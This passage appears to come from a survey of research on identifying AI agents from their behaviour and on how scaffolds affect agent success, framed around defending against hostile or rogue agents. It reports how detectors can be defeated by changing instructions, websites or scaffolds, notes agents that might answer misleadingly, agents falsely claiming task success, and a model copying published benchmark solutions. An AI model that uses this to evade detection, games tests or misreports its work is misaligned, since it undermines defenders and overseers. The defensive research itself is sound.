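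In tests outside the agents, ten questions identified the right model out of 25 with 99.0% accuracy. In an open-set test with 20 models enrolled and five left out, 30 questions were enough to name 94.7% of the enrolled models correctly and reject 89.9% of the others.

Yan and colleagues then ran seven models in each of four scaffolds (OpenClaw, Hermes, Cline and DeepSeek Harness), using one set of references for all of them. Average accuracy was 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with 30. None of the 28 agent configurations refused to answer.

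The scaffold still had some effect on recognition. With ten answers, CAPTA recognised Claude Sonnet 5 every time in Hermes but only 67.1% of the time in OpenClaw. OpenClaw adds a notice that outside content is untrusted, and the researchers think this may change the model's preferences. With 30 answers, accuracy for Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenClaw rose to 96.5%.

This is evidence that some traits of a model can survive a change of scaffold. But the test had only seven possible answers, so guessing would be right 14% of the time. Every agent also handled the same request for a weather report, a task the researchers had included when they collected the references. This match probably didn't matter much, because in a separate test without the change of scaffold, references from a neutral task still gave 99.1% accuracy on weather requests and 98.9% on flight requests.

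CAPTA's success also doesn't show that working habits, such as rereading files, are as stable as preferences, such as liking giraffes. The model gets the same preference question in every scaffold and only has to pick an option, so its answer depends little on the available tools.

Identifying a model by its answers also depends on the agent's cooperation. Yan and colleagues expect that some users or models will refuse to answer, or answer misleadingly, once they know what the questions are for. They suggest mixing the questions with genuine CAPTCHAs, which the agent must solve to continue. An agent that moves from server to server through the command line might never encounter the questions or the CAPTCHAs.

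### Recognising a model without asking it anything

Trace is better suited to that kind of intruder, because any agent that breaks into a honeypot has to leave commands there. *Say Shibboleth* describes the method as identifying the model family, not the scaffold, behind a penetration-testing agent (one that attacks a system to find its weaknesses). Knowing the family would still help a defender decide which models to enrol. But a scaffold's instructions can influence which commands an agent uses, so a match in one scaffold would not guarantee a match in another.

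*Known By Their Actions* studied agents on ordinary websites in more detail. The researchers ran 14 models in Midscene.js, a scaffold that shows the model screenshots and carries out its clicks and typing. The 1,050 tasks came in four sets, two on answering questions from Wikipedia and two on finding products on Amazon. A script in each page recorded what the agent did, and the researchers reduced each visit to 41 features, such as the pause between clicks, scroll depth and the spread of clicks across the screen.

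The measure of success was the F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most of a model's visits and is usually right when it names that model. The average over the 14 models was between 72.6% and 79.4%, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. The headline figure of 96% comes from one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, which scored 96.1% on one of the Wikipedia sets. Qwen3.5-27B scored 97.4% on the other Wikipedia set, but GLM-4.6V-Flash scored only 45.4% on one of the shopping sets.

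The classifier relied on more than differences in ability between models. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the questions in one Wikipedia set correctly and UI-TARS-1.5-7B only 3%, yet UI-TARS was easier to recognise. Across all 14 models, accuracy did not correlate significantly with recognisability. Recognition required a fairly long visit. The average F1 score was 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

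Open-set detection was much weaker. The researchers left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier separated its visits from those of the other 13, using AUROC, a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.60, and GPT-5.4 had the best result, 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite was easy to name from a known list but scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets, probably because the classifier mistook its visits for another model's.

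In another experiment, the researchers changed only the agents' instructions, telling four models to follow a fixed browsing procedure on one of the shopping sets. The F1 score of a classifier trained on ordinary visits fell from 91.7% to 44.3%, but reached 95.5% after retraining on visits with the new instructions. The models still differed from one another, but no longer in the ways that the original classifier had learned. Changing the website had a similar effect. Classifiers trained on Wikipedia visits scored about 30% on Amazon, and those trained on Amazon visits scored 26% on Wikipedia. Switching the software that served the model mattered much less, with scores of 83% to 84% in a test of three models.

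The study also varied the scaffold, running six of the models in Browser Use, which gives the model the page's HTML text as well as screenshots. Classifiers trained and tested in the same scaffold scored 80% to 83%. When the researchers trained them in one scaffold and tested them in the other, the scores fell to between 10% and 21%, about the level of guessing among six models. Training on visits from both scaffolds raised them to between 74% and 81%.

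This result probably differs from CAPTA's because it relies on a different kind of evidence. CAPTA gives the model the same question in every scaffold, whereas a click depends on what the scaffold shows the model and which actions it allows. A defender could still easily tell the models apart in Midscene.js and Browser Use, but needed examples from both scaffolds to do so.

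## The view that scaffolds change behaviour but leave marks of their own

According to a third view, a new scaffold changes an agent's behaviour, but the new behaviour is also regular, so defenders can learn to recognise it. An operator who moves a model to another scaffold therefore replaces one behavioural signature with another. If a classifier recognises models in Midscene.js but not in Browser Use, it has probably learned something about Midscene.js, which is what we should expect on this view.

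A scaffold's marks can help defenders only if some of them come from the scaffold itself, not just from its pairing with a particular model. A crossed experiment, which runs several models in each of several scaffolds, can test this by showing which patterns appear in a scaffold whichever model is running and which follow a model between scaffolds.

### Two models in three scaffolds

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on the same 50 tasks in each of three scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands), for 300 runs in total. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work such as fixing bugs, building software and training models. Each run had a 15-minute limit.

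The researchers kept the instructions almost identical, so the differences should come mainly from the scaffolds' tools, how they handle retries and what they put into the context. For example, Goose gives the model a list of the project's files at the start, while OpenCode leaves the model to look for them. OpenHands can delegate parts of a job to other agents.

In this table, the first number in each pair is for Qwen and the second for MiniMax:

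| | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 48% / 38% | 50% / 46% | 50% / 46% |
| Tokens per solved task | 28,142 / 36,950 | 1,147,740 / 1,546,977 | 841,201 / 843,286 |
| Average turns per task | 18.0 / 25.3 | 21.7 / 27.5 | 26.0 / 24.2 |

The overall success rate hardly depended on the scaffold. The largest gap was 8 percentage points (95% interval 0 to 18), between Goose and the other two scaffolds with MiniMax. The one larger difference was on the eight tasks that involved writing a program from scratch, where OpenHands succeeded 69% of the time and the other two 38%.

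The number of tokens used per solved task, counting those from failed runs, differed far more. OpenCode used about 40 times as many as Goose with either model, whereas changing the model within a scaffold changed the number by about a third at most.

OpenCode took only slightly more turns than Goose, so most of the gap must come from the number of tokens in each turn. Vats and Golev also point to "no-action turns", in which the agent neither changes a file nor issues a new command. OpenCode averaged about two of these per task and Goose 0.2 to 0.3. Each one uses many tokens because the scaffold sends the whole conversation to the model again. But two turns out of about 22 can account for only around a tenth of OpenCode's tokens, and a turn spent on reasoning may still be useful.

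The fortyfold figure needs some caution because Goose may count tokens differently, which Vats and Golev mention as a possible factor. With Qwen, the figure works out at about 26,000 tokens per turn in OpenCode and only 750 in Goose, which is very little for a request that should contain the instructions, the tool list and the conversation so far. The gap is much smaller between OpenCode and OpenHands, whose reported totals include the same kinds of tokens. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens as OpenHands with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax.

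The researchers also sorted the runs by how they ended:

| How the run ended | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 23 / 17 | 25 / 22 | 25 / 21 |
| Stopped without claiming success | 20 / 15 | 15 / 16 | 3 / 1 |
| Claimed success but failed the tests | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 8 |
| Ran out of time | 3 / 7 | 5 / 10 | 5 / 6 |
| Ran out of turns | 1 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 6 |
| Scaffold exited with an error | 2 / 2 | 4 / 1 | 4 / 7 |
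| Fault in the test system | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

The counts of solved tasks are slightly below the success rates in some cells, presumably because the sorting rules check for errors and timeouts first.

The pattern of failures depends more on the scaffold than on the model. With both models, Goose usually failed by stopping, while OpenHands often wrongly reported success or ran out of turns. Vats and Golev conclude that Goose stops cleanly when it is stuck, while OpenHands keeps working towards an answer.

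But some of the differences have simpler explanations. OpenCode never ran out of turns because it had no turn limit in this experiment, whereas the other two had a limit of 40. A run counts as claiming success only if the agent sent an explicit signal that it had finished. Goose and OpenCode had no failures in which the agent claimed success in 200 runs, but this may be because they don't send the signal. The model also made some difference, since Goose ran out of turns once with Qwen and eight times with MiniMax.

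For detection, it hardly matters whether a recurring pattern comes from an agent's persistence or from the way the software ends a run. But how a single run ends is weak evidence of which scaffold was used. Runs stopped without claiming success in 4 of 100 cases in OpenHands, compared with 35 in Goose and 31 in OpenCode, so such an ending makes OpenHands unlikely but barely helps an observer choose between the other two. Vats and Golev didn't build a detector, so their results show that scaffolds have regular effects, but not how reliably an observer could identify a scaffold from those effects.

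### Measuring the distance between configurations

How large is the effect of a scaffold compared with the effect of a model? Oderinwale offers one estimate, using a software library called ProcGrep. The library turns each coding run into a sequence of procedures, which are recurring groups of actions such as searching, reading and editing. It then compares how often two agents use each procedure, with a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

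*JSD*(*a*, *b*) = *H*((*a* + *b*) / 2) − ½*H*(*a*) − ½*H*(*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the two agents' distributions of procedures, and *H* is entropy, which is higher when an agent spreads its behaviour over more procedures. The result is 0 if both agents use the procedures in the same proportions and 1 if they have no procedure in common.

Claude 3.5 in SWE-agent and Claude 3.5 in Agentless were 0.533 apart. Models from different generations of the same family were 0.518 apart on average, and a model trained on another model's recorded runs was only 0.250 from its teacher. By this measure, changing Claude 3.5's scaffold changed its behaviour about as much as replacing it with an older or newer Claude would.

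This is only one pair of scaffolds, and an extreme one, because Agentless fixes the order of steps in advance. ProcGrep predicted the next action 82% of the time in Agentless, but only 46% to 61% of the time for the Claude and GPT models in SWE-agent. Two scaffolds that both let the model choose the order would probably differ less.

The same rigidity made the scaffold easy to recognise. Oderinwale reports nearly perfect identification of Agentless and of Moatless, another scaffold with a constrained sequence of steps. In SWE-agent, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were hard to tell apart, with F1 scores of 0.20 to 0.30, although they come from different companies. A scaffold can therefore be easy to identify even when the models running in it are hard to distinguish.

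A count of procedures leaves out the situation in which an agent chose each one. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, start from a measure that follows a run step by step. For two configurations *A* and *B*, the difference at a single step is

*D* = Σ *p*(action) × ln [*p*(action) / *q*(action)]

where *p* is the probability that *A* takes an action in that situation, *q* is the probability that *B* takes it, and the sum covers all the possible actions. This quantity is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence between whole trajectories is the expected sum of these differences over a run of *A*:

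*K*(*A*, *B*) = *E* [*D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₙ]

*E* is the average over the situations that *A* reaches. The environment's behaviour cancels out because it responds to a given action in the same way whichever configuration took it.

Suppose a task has two steps. At the first, *A* runs the tests with probability 0.8 and edits the code immediately with probability 0.2, while *B* does each half the time. The difference is

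0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19

After running the tests, *A* reads the code with probability 0.9 and edits it with probability 0.1, while *B*'s probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The difference here is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.23

After an immediate edit, *A* and *B* behave identically, so the difference is 0. Since *A* runs the tests first in 80% of its runs, the total is

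*K* = 0.19 + 0.8 × 0.23 + 0.2 × 0 ≈ 0.37

An observer who knew all these probabilities could use the result to calculate how much evidence to expect. One run of *A* would typically favour *A* over *B* by *e*^0.37, or about 1.5 to 1, which is hardly enough to act on. Ten independent runs would favour it by about 40 to 1. Small differences in behaviour can therefore be enough for identification if the observer sees many runs, or long ones.

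Measuring *K* directly means running every configuration and comparing every pair, so Fujikawa and colleagues use a shortcut. They take a fixed set of recorded runs and calculate how likely each configuration would have been to take each recorded action. They then take the logarithms of these probabilities and subtract the configuration's own average. The resulting list of numbers is the configuration's position on a map, where configurations with similar lists are close together. They can place a new configuration on the map without running it in the environment.

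The researchers checked the map against direct measurements for eight models, all in the same scaffold. It ranked the 28 pairs of models by divergence almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but typically overestimated the divergence by a factor of 7.5. The map is therefore good for finding which configurations behave most alike, but not for calculating how many runs a detector would need.

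To test scaffolds, Fujikawa and colleagues combined 12 models with 12 scaffolds. The basic scaffold showed the model the first observation and the last four steps, then asked for an action straight away. Variants could retrieve relevant earlier steps or summarise the history, have the model rewrite a plan before each action, or let it reason in writing first. Adding one of these components moves a model to a new position on the map. If the components' effects are additive, adding two together should move the model by the sum of their separate movements.

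The prediction was approximately right. The researchers compared the directions of the predicted and actual movements using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. On τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to help a simulated user, the median cosine for two components was 0.90, and the actual movement was 98% as long as predicted. The match was closest for retrieval and planning, with a cosine of 0.97. It was worst for planning and written reasoning, with a cosine of 0.81 and an actual movement only 74% as long as predicted, perhaps because the two components do partly the same job. For three components, the cosine was 0.82. With six of the models, the two-component cosine was 0.81 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

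If effects add up this well, defenders wouldn't have to study every combination of known components. For each model, the researchers measured five scaffolds and could estimate the positions of the other seven. On their plot, a given component also seems to move different models in roughly the same direction. A mark of the scaffold would look like this, but the researchers did not analyse it. The direction of greatest variation on the plot separated the models, not the scaffolds.

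That last result seems to conflict with Oderinwale's, but it came from much milder changes of scaffold. All 12 scaffolds had the same tools, general instructions and action format, so the experiment doesn't cover a move from a bare command line to a scaffold with its own editing tools. The method also requires the probability that a model assigns to a given action, which is usually available only for open-weight models. Defenders can calculate this for a model they have downloaded but not for an intruder's agent, so they can use the map to decide which configurations to study but not to identify that agent.

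### Marks that reach a website

The evidence so far comes from detailed logs of coding work, which the operator of a target system doesn't have. Websites do receive marks of the scaffold, however. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) compared AI agents with scripted bots, which follow fixed rules and contain no language model, when both used the same browser tools. Their network connections had identical fingerprints, so this kind of mark must come from the tool rather than the model.

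Ordinary Chrome browsers also matched several of the automated set-ups, so the connection alone couldn't separate software from people. Behaviour on the page distinguished them better. In a test of 600 visits, all four classifiers recognised all 24 human visits but sometimes confused bots and agents. One labelled 47 of the 360 bot visits as agents.

A scaffold also determines what information a model receives about a page. Skyvern relies mainly on screenshots, Browser Use on the page's HTML code, and AutoGen on the accessibility tree, a simplified list of the page's buttons, links and fields. A model that works from screenshots may have to scroll to bring a button into view, while the HTML may already include it. The website then records different behaviour even if both models would make the same decision with the same information.

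Kang and colleagues designed five exercises to bring out such differences. In one, a button appears only when the pointer is over a panel. In another, the labels in the page's code contradict the text on the screen. A simple decision tree that combined these interactions with evidence from timing and network connections identified all six agents, the human visitors and the conventional crawlers without error. Its F1 score was above 60% after only three requests. Skyvern, Browser Use and AutoGen shared a model, so the tree must have told them apart by their scaffolds. The test covered one website and a short list of possible answers, so the tree might not do as well elsewhere.

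In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) measured the interactions in more detail. They studied seven browsing agents: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits to a test website, where it booked flights, shopped or wrote in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks for comparison.

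The researchers used 50 features of typing, scrolling and pointer movement. They also collected browser fingerprints, which are details of the browser and computer such as screen size and installed fonts. These were the classifier's F1 scores for agents and humans together:

| Evidence | Same tasks in training and testing | New task in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 82% | not tested |
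| Typing, scrolling and pointer | 99.9% | 63% to 80% |
| Both | 100% | 93% to 97% |

Browser fingerprints did worse in the first test because they largely describe the computer. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome produced the same fingerprint when they ran on the same Mac. But the fingerprint doesn't change with the task, so it kept the combined classifier accurate when the agents did new tasks. Typing and scrolling features were much less stable, as were the earlier classifiers trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon.

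Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria found that agents differed in how they entered text and in whether they scrolled in stages or went straight to an item. Pointer movement mainly helped separate agents from humans. The researchers traced some marks to the source code of the two open-source agents, Skyvern and Browser Use. Skyvern's typing rhythm matched an interval written into its code. Browser Use's rhythm did not match its code, probably because the browser processed keystrokes in bursts, but the code did explain another of its form-filling habits. Changing Skyvern's model would presumably leave its typing rhythm the same, but updating Skyvern itself might change it.

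The researchers then turned on the free AI-bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. The controls fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so the controls probably relied on Manus identifying itself. FP-Agent's classifier recognised all seven agents, but the comparison favours it because it had been trained on examples of those same agents and was designed only to choose from a known list, not to identify new agents.

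A website can learn a lot about a visitor from a single request, even without observing behaviour. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six AI agents to test sites with different protections. Some agents got past every protection, but the network connection, request headers and browser fingerprint together distinguished all six from human visitors and from one another. The human examples came from the researchers' own computers, so the study doesn't show how many real visitors with unusual browsers would look like agents.

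Fayolle and colleagues also found that measures meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect. This is likely because a disguise changes some details but not others, producing a combination that real browsers rarely have. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria describe something similar in Skyvern, which appeared to override parts of its browser fingerprint and ended up with one that no other agent or participant shared. They also asked the agents to type text instead of pasting it. Only Claude for Chrome switched, and its typing was distinctive too.

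These cases fit the third view well because in each a change produced a new mark, but they don't show that every change will. The agents in these studies were mostly not trying hard to pass for human, and Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria expect the current marks to weaken as agents get better at imitating people.

### Products that combine a model and a scaffold

Many of these results are hard to interpret because commercial products such as Claude for Chrome combine a model and a scaffold, and a classifier may rely on either or both.

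Whether a classifier relies on the software or the model matters once either one changes. If Anthropic puts a new model into Claude for Chrome, a classifier that relies on the software will keep working, but one that relies on the model may fail. The reverse may happen if an operator runs the old model in Browser Use instead. Tests on the original product can't show which will happen, however many visits they include.

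Five of the seven agents in *FP-Agent* and three of the six in Kang and colleagues' study are products of this kind. Comparing two products from one company helps only a little. ChatGPT Agent and Atlas, both from OpenAI, enter text and scroll differently. This suggests that their software causes the difference, but they may also use different models.

Even with open-source scaffolds, the scaffold's effects can still be hard to separate from the model's. Oderinwale had recordings of Moatless only with DeepSeek-V3 and of DARS, another coding scaffold, only with DeepSeek-R1. The most distinctive pair of actions for DARS, searching the repository and then creating a file, occurred at about 32 times the baseline rate. That pattern could come from DARS, DeepSeek-R1 or the two together. Claude 3.5 was the only model that appeared in two scaffolds.

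The best evidence that scaffolds leave their own marks therefore comes from experiments that separate the scaffold's effects from the model's. Vats and Golev found similar failures with two models, Kang and colleagues distinguished three scaffolds running the same model, and *Proof-of-Agentness* found the same connection fingerprint with no model. The near-perfect scores for commercial products show that defenders can recognise those products, which is useful, but they are weak evidence that a scaffold remains recognisable when its model changes.

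### Public and private scaffolds

Defenders can collect examples of a popular scaffold's behaviour before they encounter it in an attack. They can install it and run it with several models, and if it is open source, they can read the code to find out which patterns are likely to last. One set of examples may then help against many operators who use that scaffold. *Say Shibboleth* tries to identify scaffolds in this way among agents that attack computers.

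But a popular scaffold has many legitimate users. Suppose a website receives 10,000 visits a week through Browser Use, of which ten are attacks. A detector that recognised Browser Use perfectly would flag all 10,000. The website could block the scaffold or watch those visits more closely, but it would need evidence of harmful behaviour to identify the ten attacks.

Recognising a private scaffold would be much more informative than recognising a widely used one, because it may have very few users, but defenders have no examples of it. An open-set detector would at best label it "none of these", and it would give the same label to a student's experiment, a company's internal tool or a recent update to a well-known product. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed several times during Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria's study, probably because OpenAI was updating the agent.

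However, few private scaffolds are entirely new. An operator who writes a new control loop may still use a common browser tool, and the results of *Proof-of-Agentness* suggest that the tool's connection fingerprint would remain. From that fingerprint, a defender could infer that a visit is probably automated and which software drives the browser, but not who wrote the rest of the scaffold or which model is running.

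Defenders can also use marks from an unidentified scaffold to connect events. If several break-ins show the same unfamiliar pattern, the same scaffold may have been used in all of them, and an investigator who recovers one copy can run it to collect examples of its marks. This would be especially useful against a rogue AI lineage, because copies that inherit a successful scaffold also inherit its marks. An organisation that encounters only one copy has nothing to compare it with, so defenders would have to share their records to notice the pattern.

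## How much task success changes with the scaffold

An operator who moves a model to an unfamiliar scaffold gains little if the agent then fails at its task. Researchers who have run the same model in several scaffolds report that the choice of scaffold changed its success rate by anywhere from about one percentage point to more than 70. Most of this research concerns programming, office work or web research, and none of the main studies was designed to measure how well an agent breaks into computers or copies itself. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how much capability a hostile operator would lose by changing scaffolds.

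### Studies that found large differences

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest comparisons, with 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks were used to compare a specialised scaffold with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small selection of GitHub problems. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

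Some models on this leaderboard score very differently with different scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes its figures for SWE-bench Verified Mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the problems with SWE-agent and 34% with the general-purpose scaffold, while GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. According to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who reanalysed the leaderboard's data, SWE-agent gives the model a special interface for editing code, whereas the general-purpose scaffold makes it write every action as a Python program. The two scaffolds have little in common, so the comparison shows how much replacing the whole scaffold can matter, but not which part is responsible.

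A scaffold can also raise a score in ways that would be useless outside the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues found that one scaffold for airline customer service had examples from the benchmark in its instructions, and they excluded its results.

A similar doubt applies to a much-quoted result for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that the model solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. This 9.5-point gain from changing the scaffold is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of the six leading models in SEAL.

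But many of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were faulty. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 and had to repair or remove 480. It also found that a frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When access was blocked, the model still solved only 237 of those 351. A scaffold that makes it easier to search the web could therefore score higher without making the model a better programmer. It is unknown whether this contributed to Claude Code's lead.

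In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled experiment and registered the hypotheses before collecting the data. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web searches, calculations and reading files. Starace tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each question. ReAct lets the model alternate freely between reasoning and acting. Planner-Actor-Rater splits the work into three roles, one of which reviews progress. Planner-then-executor makes the model write a full plan before it gets any tools.

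The widest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7, which answered 56% of the harder questions correctly in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater. Different tools may account for much of this 28-point gap. ReAct had no text editor and had a full browser instead of web search, and Opus did about equally well in the two scaffolds that shared a set of tools. The gap also excludes runs that crashed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service. About a fifth of Opus's runs on the harder questions crashed this way in the two scaffolds that shared tools, and the gap shrinks to 14 points if crashes count as failures.

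The order of work can matter even when the tools are the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 23% of the easier questions correctly when it had to plan first, clearly fewer than in Planner-Actor-Rater. Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to do better when it planned first, answering 86% of the harder questions correctly compared with 75% in Planner-Actor-Rater, though chance may explain some of that difference.

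### A study that found small differences

After repairing SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 remaining tasks. One scaffold was mini-swe-agent, which has only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The others were OpenCode and Pi, a small scaffold that adds tools for reading and editing files. The agents had no internet access except to the model itself, so they couldn't look up the answers. They solved these shares of the tasks:

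| | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Because every configuration attempted the same tasks, the researchers could count the tasks that a model solved in one scaffold but not in another. GLM-5.3 solved 12 tasks only in Pi and 11 only in OpenCode, which is no real difference. Inkling solved 18 only in Pi and 66 only in OpenCode, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Only one of the six comparisons for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 was statistically significant, with a difference of 1.7 points.

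A model that solves 96% of the tasks in every scaffold might still work better in one of them, because most of the tasks are too easy to show a difference. Dan and colleagues also selected 51 especially hard tasks. Inkling solved 21 of these in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of 22 percentage points, which is about three times as wide as on the full set. Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45 of the hard tasks, depending on the scaffold, and GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44. The high scores on the full set therefore hide part of the scaffold's effect on Inkling, but GLM-5.3 seems to work equally well in all three scaffolds.

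Vats and Golev's crossed experiment also found small effects, with a gap of at most 8 points between scaffolds, even though its success rates were far below the maximum. So high scores can't be the only reason some studies find little difference between scaffolds.

### What a share of variance means

Dan and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in run success each factor explained. The task explained 32%, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The pairing of model and scaffold explained another 0.4%, and the remaining 65% was variation in individual runs. Even when the scaffold explains so little of the variance, success rates can differ between scaffolds by enough to matter to an operator.

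The reason is that each run either succeeds or fails. If the average success rate is *p*, the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose that an operator uses two scaffolds equally often and their success rates differ by *d*. Each is then *d*/2 from the average, and the scaffold's share of the variance is

share = (*d*/2)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

At an average success rate of 50%, the denominator is 0.25 and the formula simplifies to *d*². A 5-point gap therefore explains 0.25% of the variance (0.05²), and a 24-point gap explains about 5.8%. Even the 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 in Starace's experiment explains only about 9%.

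The same calculation for Inkling alone, extended to three scaffolds, attributes about 1% of the variance to the scaffold, although moving from OpenCode to Pi lowered Inkling's success rate by 7.5 points. The choice of model explained only 2.7% of the variance, even though Inkling's success rate was on average about 8 points lower than that of the other two models. Most of the variance in single runs comes from differences in task difficulty and from luck.

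Another reason for caution about the 0.3% is that it measures only average differences between scaffolds. Each configuration attempted each task once, so if a scaffold helped on some tasks and hurt on others, that variation would be counted in the unexplained 65%, not in the scaffold's share.

Gundlach and colleagues analysed the leaderboard data of Kapoor and colleagues and reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did, after allowing for the benchmark and the price of the run. They used overall benchmark scores, in which the luck of individual runs has largely averaged out, so the shares of variation they attribute to scaffolds and models are bound to be larger than in an analysis of individual runs. Most of the scaffolds in the data also ran on only one benchmark, which makes a scaffold's effect hard to separate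 from the benchmark's. The researchers call the work a first pass, and Claude Opus carried out the analysis under their guidance.

The comparison also depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers choose. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that scaffolds often matter as much as models or more, but only for long tasks and frontier models of similar ability. Six such models will score close together. Dan and colleagues included one clearly weaker model and three general-purpose coding scaffolds, which makes the model look more important. For an operator deciding whether to switch scaffolds, the difference in task success between them on the operator's own model and task is more useful than either ratio.

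### The same scaffold on different tasks

The gap can change enormously from one kind of task to another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, combined four models with four scaffolds: Codex, OpenCode, Pi and DeepAgents, which comes from the company LangChain. They matched the tools that agents could use and the resources available to them, and ran every task four times. The table gives each model's success rate in its worst and best scaffold on four of their benchmarks:

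| | GitHub problems | Command-line work | Customer services | Long-context planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31–36% | 38–46% | 38–49% | 21–51% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31–63% | 22–40% | 45–51% | 13–87% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 11–49% | 31–44% | 40–44% | 8–54% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15–27% | 26–29% | 23–31% | 9–36% |

The gap between scaffolds for MiniMax M3 was 6 points on customer services and 74 on long-context planning, where an agent has to keep track of a lot of information and leave everything in exactly the right state. All four models did best on these planning tasks in Codex. This may be because of how Codex manages a long context, but the experiment compared whole scaffolds, so it can't confirm this.

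Task difficulty is probably part of the explanation too. Kimi K3 solved at least 96% of the repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks in every scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved 11% in two scaffolds and 29% in another. The two studies share only one scaffold, Pi, so the choice of scaffolds may also have contributed. But a model plausibly needs less help from its scaffold on tasks that are easy for it. If so, an operator would lose least by switching scaffolds when the agent's job is well within its abilities.

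In Starace's experiment, harder questions widened the gap between the best and worst scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 but not for Claude Haiku 4.5. After excluding the crashed runs, the gap for Opus was 3 points on the easier questions and 28 on the harder ones, while for Haiku it was about 25 points on both.

### When two models change places

If one scaffold were simply better than another, every model would gain from moving to it. Both *When Agents Fail* and Li and colleagues found that this is not how scaffolds work. Li and colleagues tested five models in four scaffolds that accept any model, and added Codex for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Code for Claude Opus 5. These are the shares of the 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that each configuration solved:

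| | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 35% | 30% | 41% | 49% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 52% | 60% | 54% | 56% (Codex) |
| GLM-5.3 | 41% | 43% | 32% | 41% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 11% | 17% | 11% | 29% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3% | 10% | 6% | 8% | 10% (DeepSeek Harness) |

Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands and lost to it by 30 in Pi. With one run on each of 63 tasks, the standard error of a difference between two models is roughly 9 points, so Claude's lead in OpenHands could be chance. The 38-point swing between scaffolds is much less likely to be chance, because it is about three times its own standard error. We can therefore be fairly confident that Pi suits GPT-6 Astra better than it suits Claude Opus 5.

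*When Agents Fail* reports a similar case. On GitHub problems, MiniMax M3 beat DeepSeek V4 Flash by 31 points in OpenCode but lost to it by 6 points in Codex. Here too, one lead is large, but the other is small enough that it may not be real.

Li and colleagues read recorded runs to find out why the same scaffold suits some models and not others. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image and made the same mistake in two scaffolds, starting an image editor in a way that made it hang. In openJiuwen, the command line reported a timeout after 300 seconds. Kimi K3 then identified the problem, checked the image and finished the task in 11 minutes. Pi has no default time limit for commands, so the model received no further output and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline.

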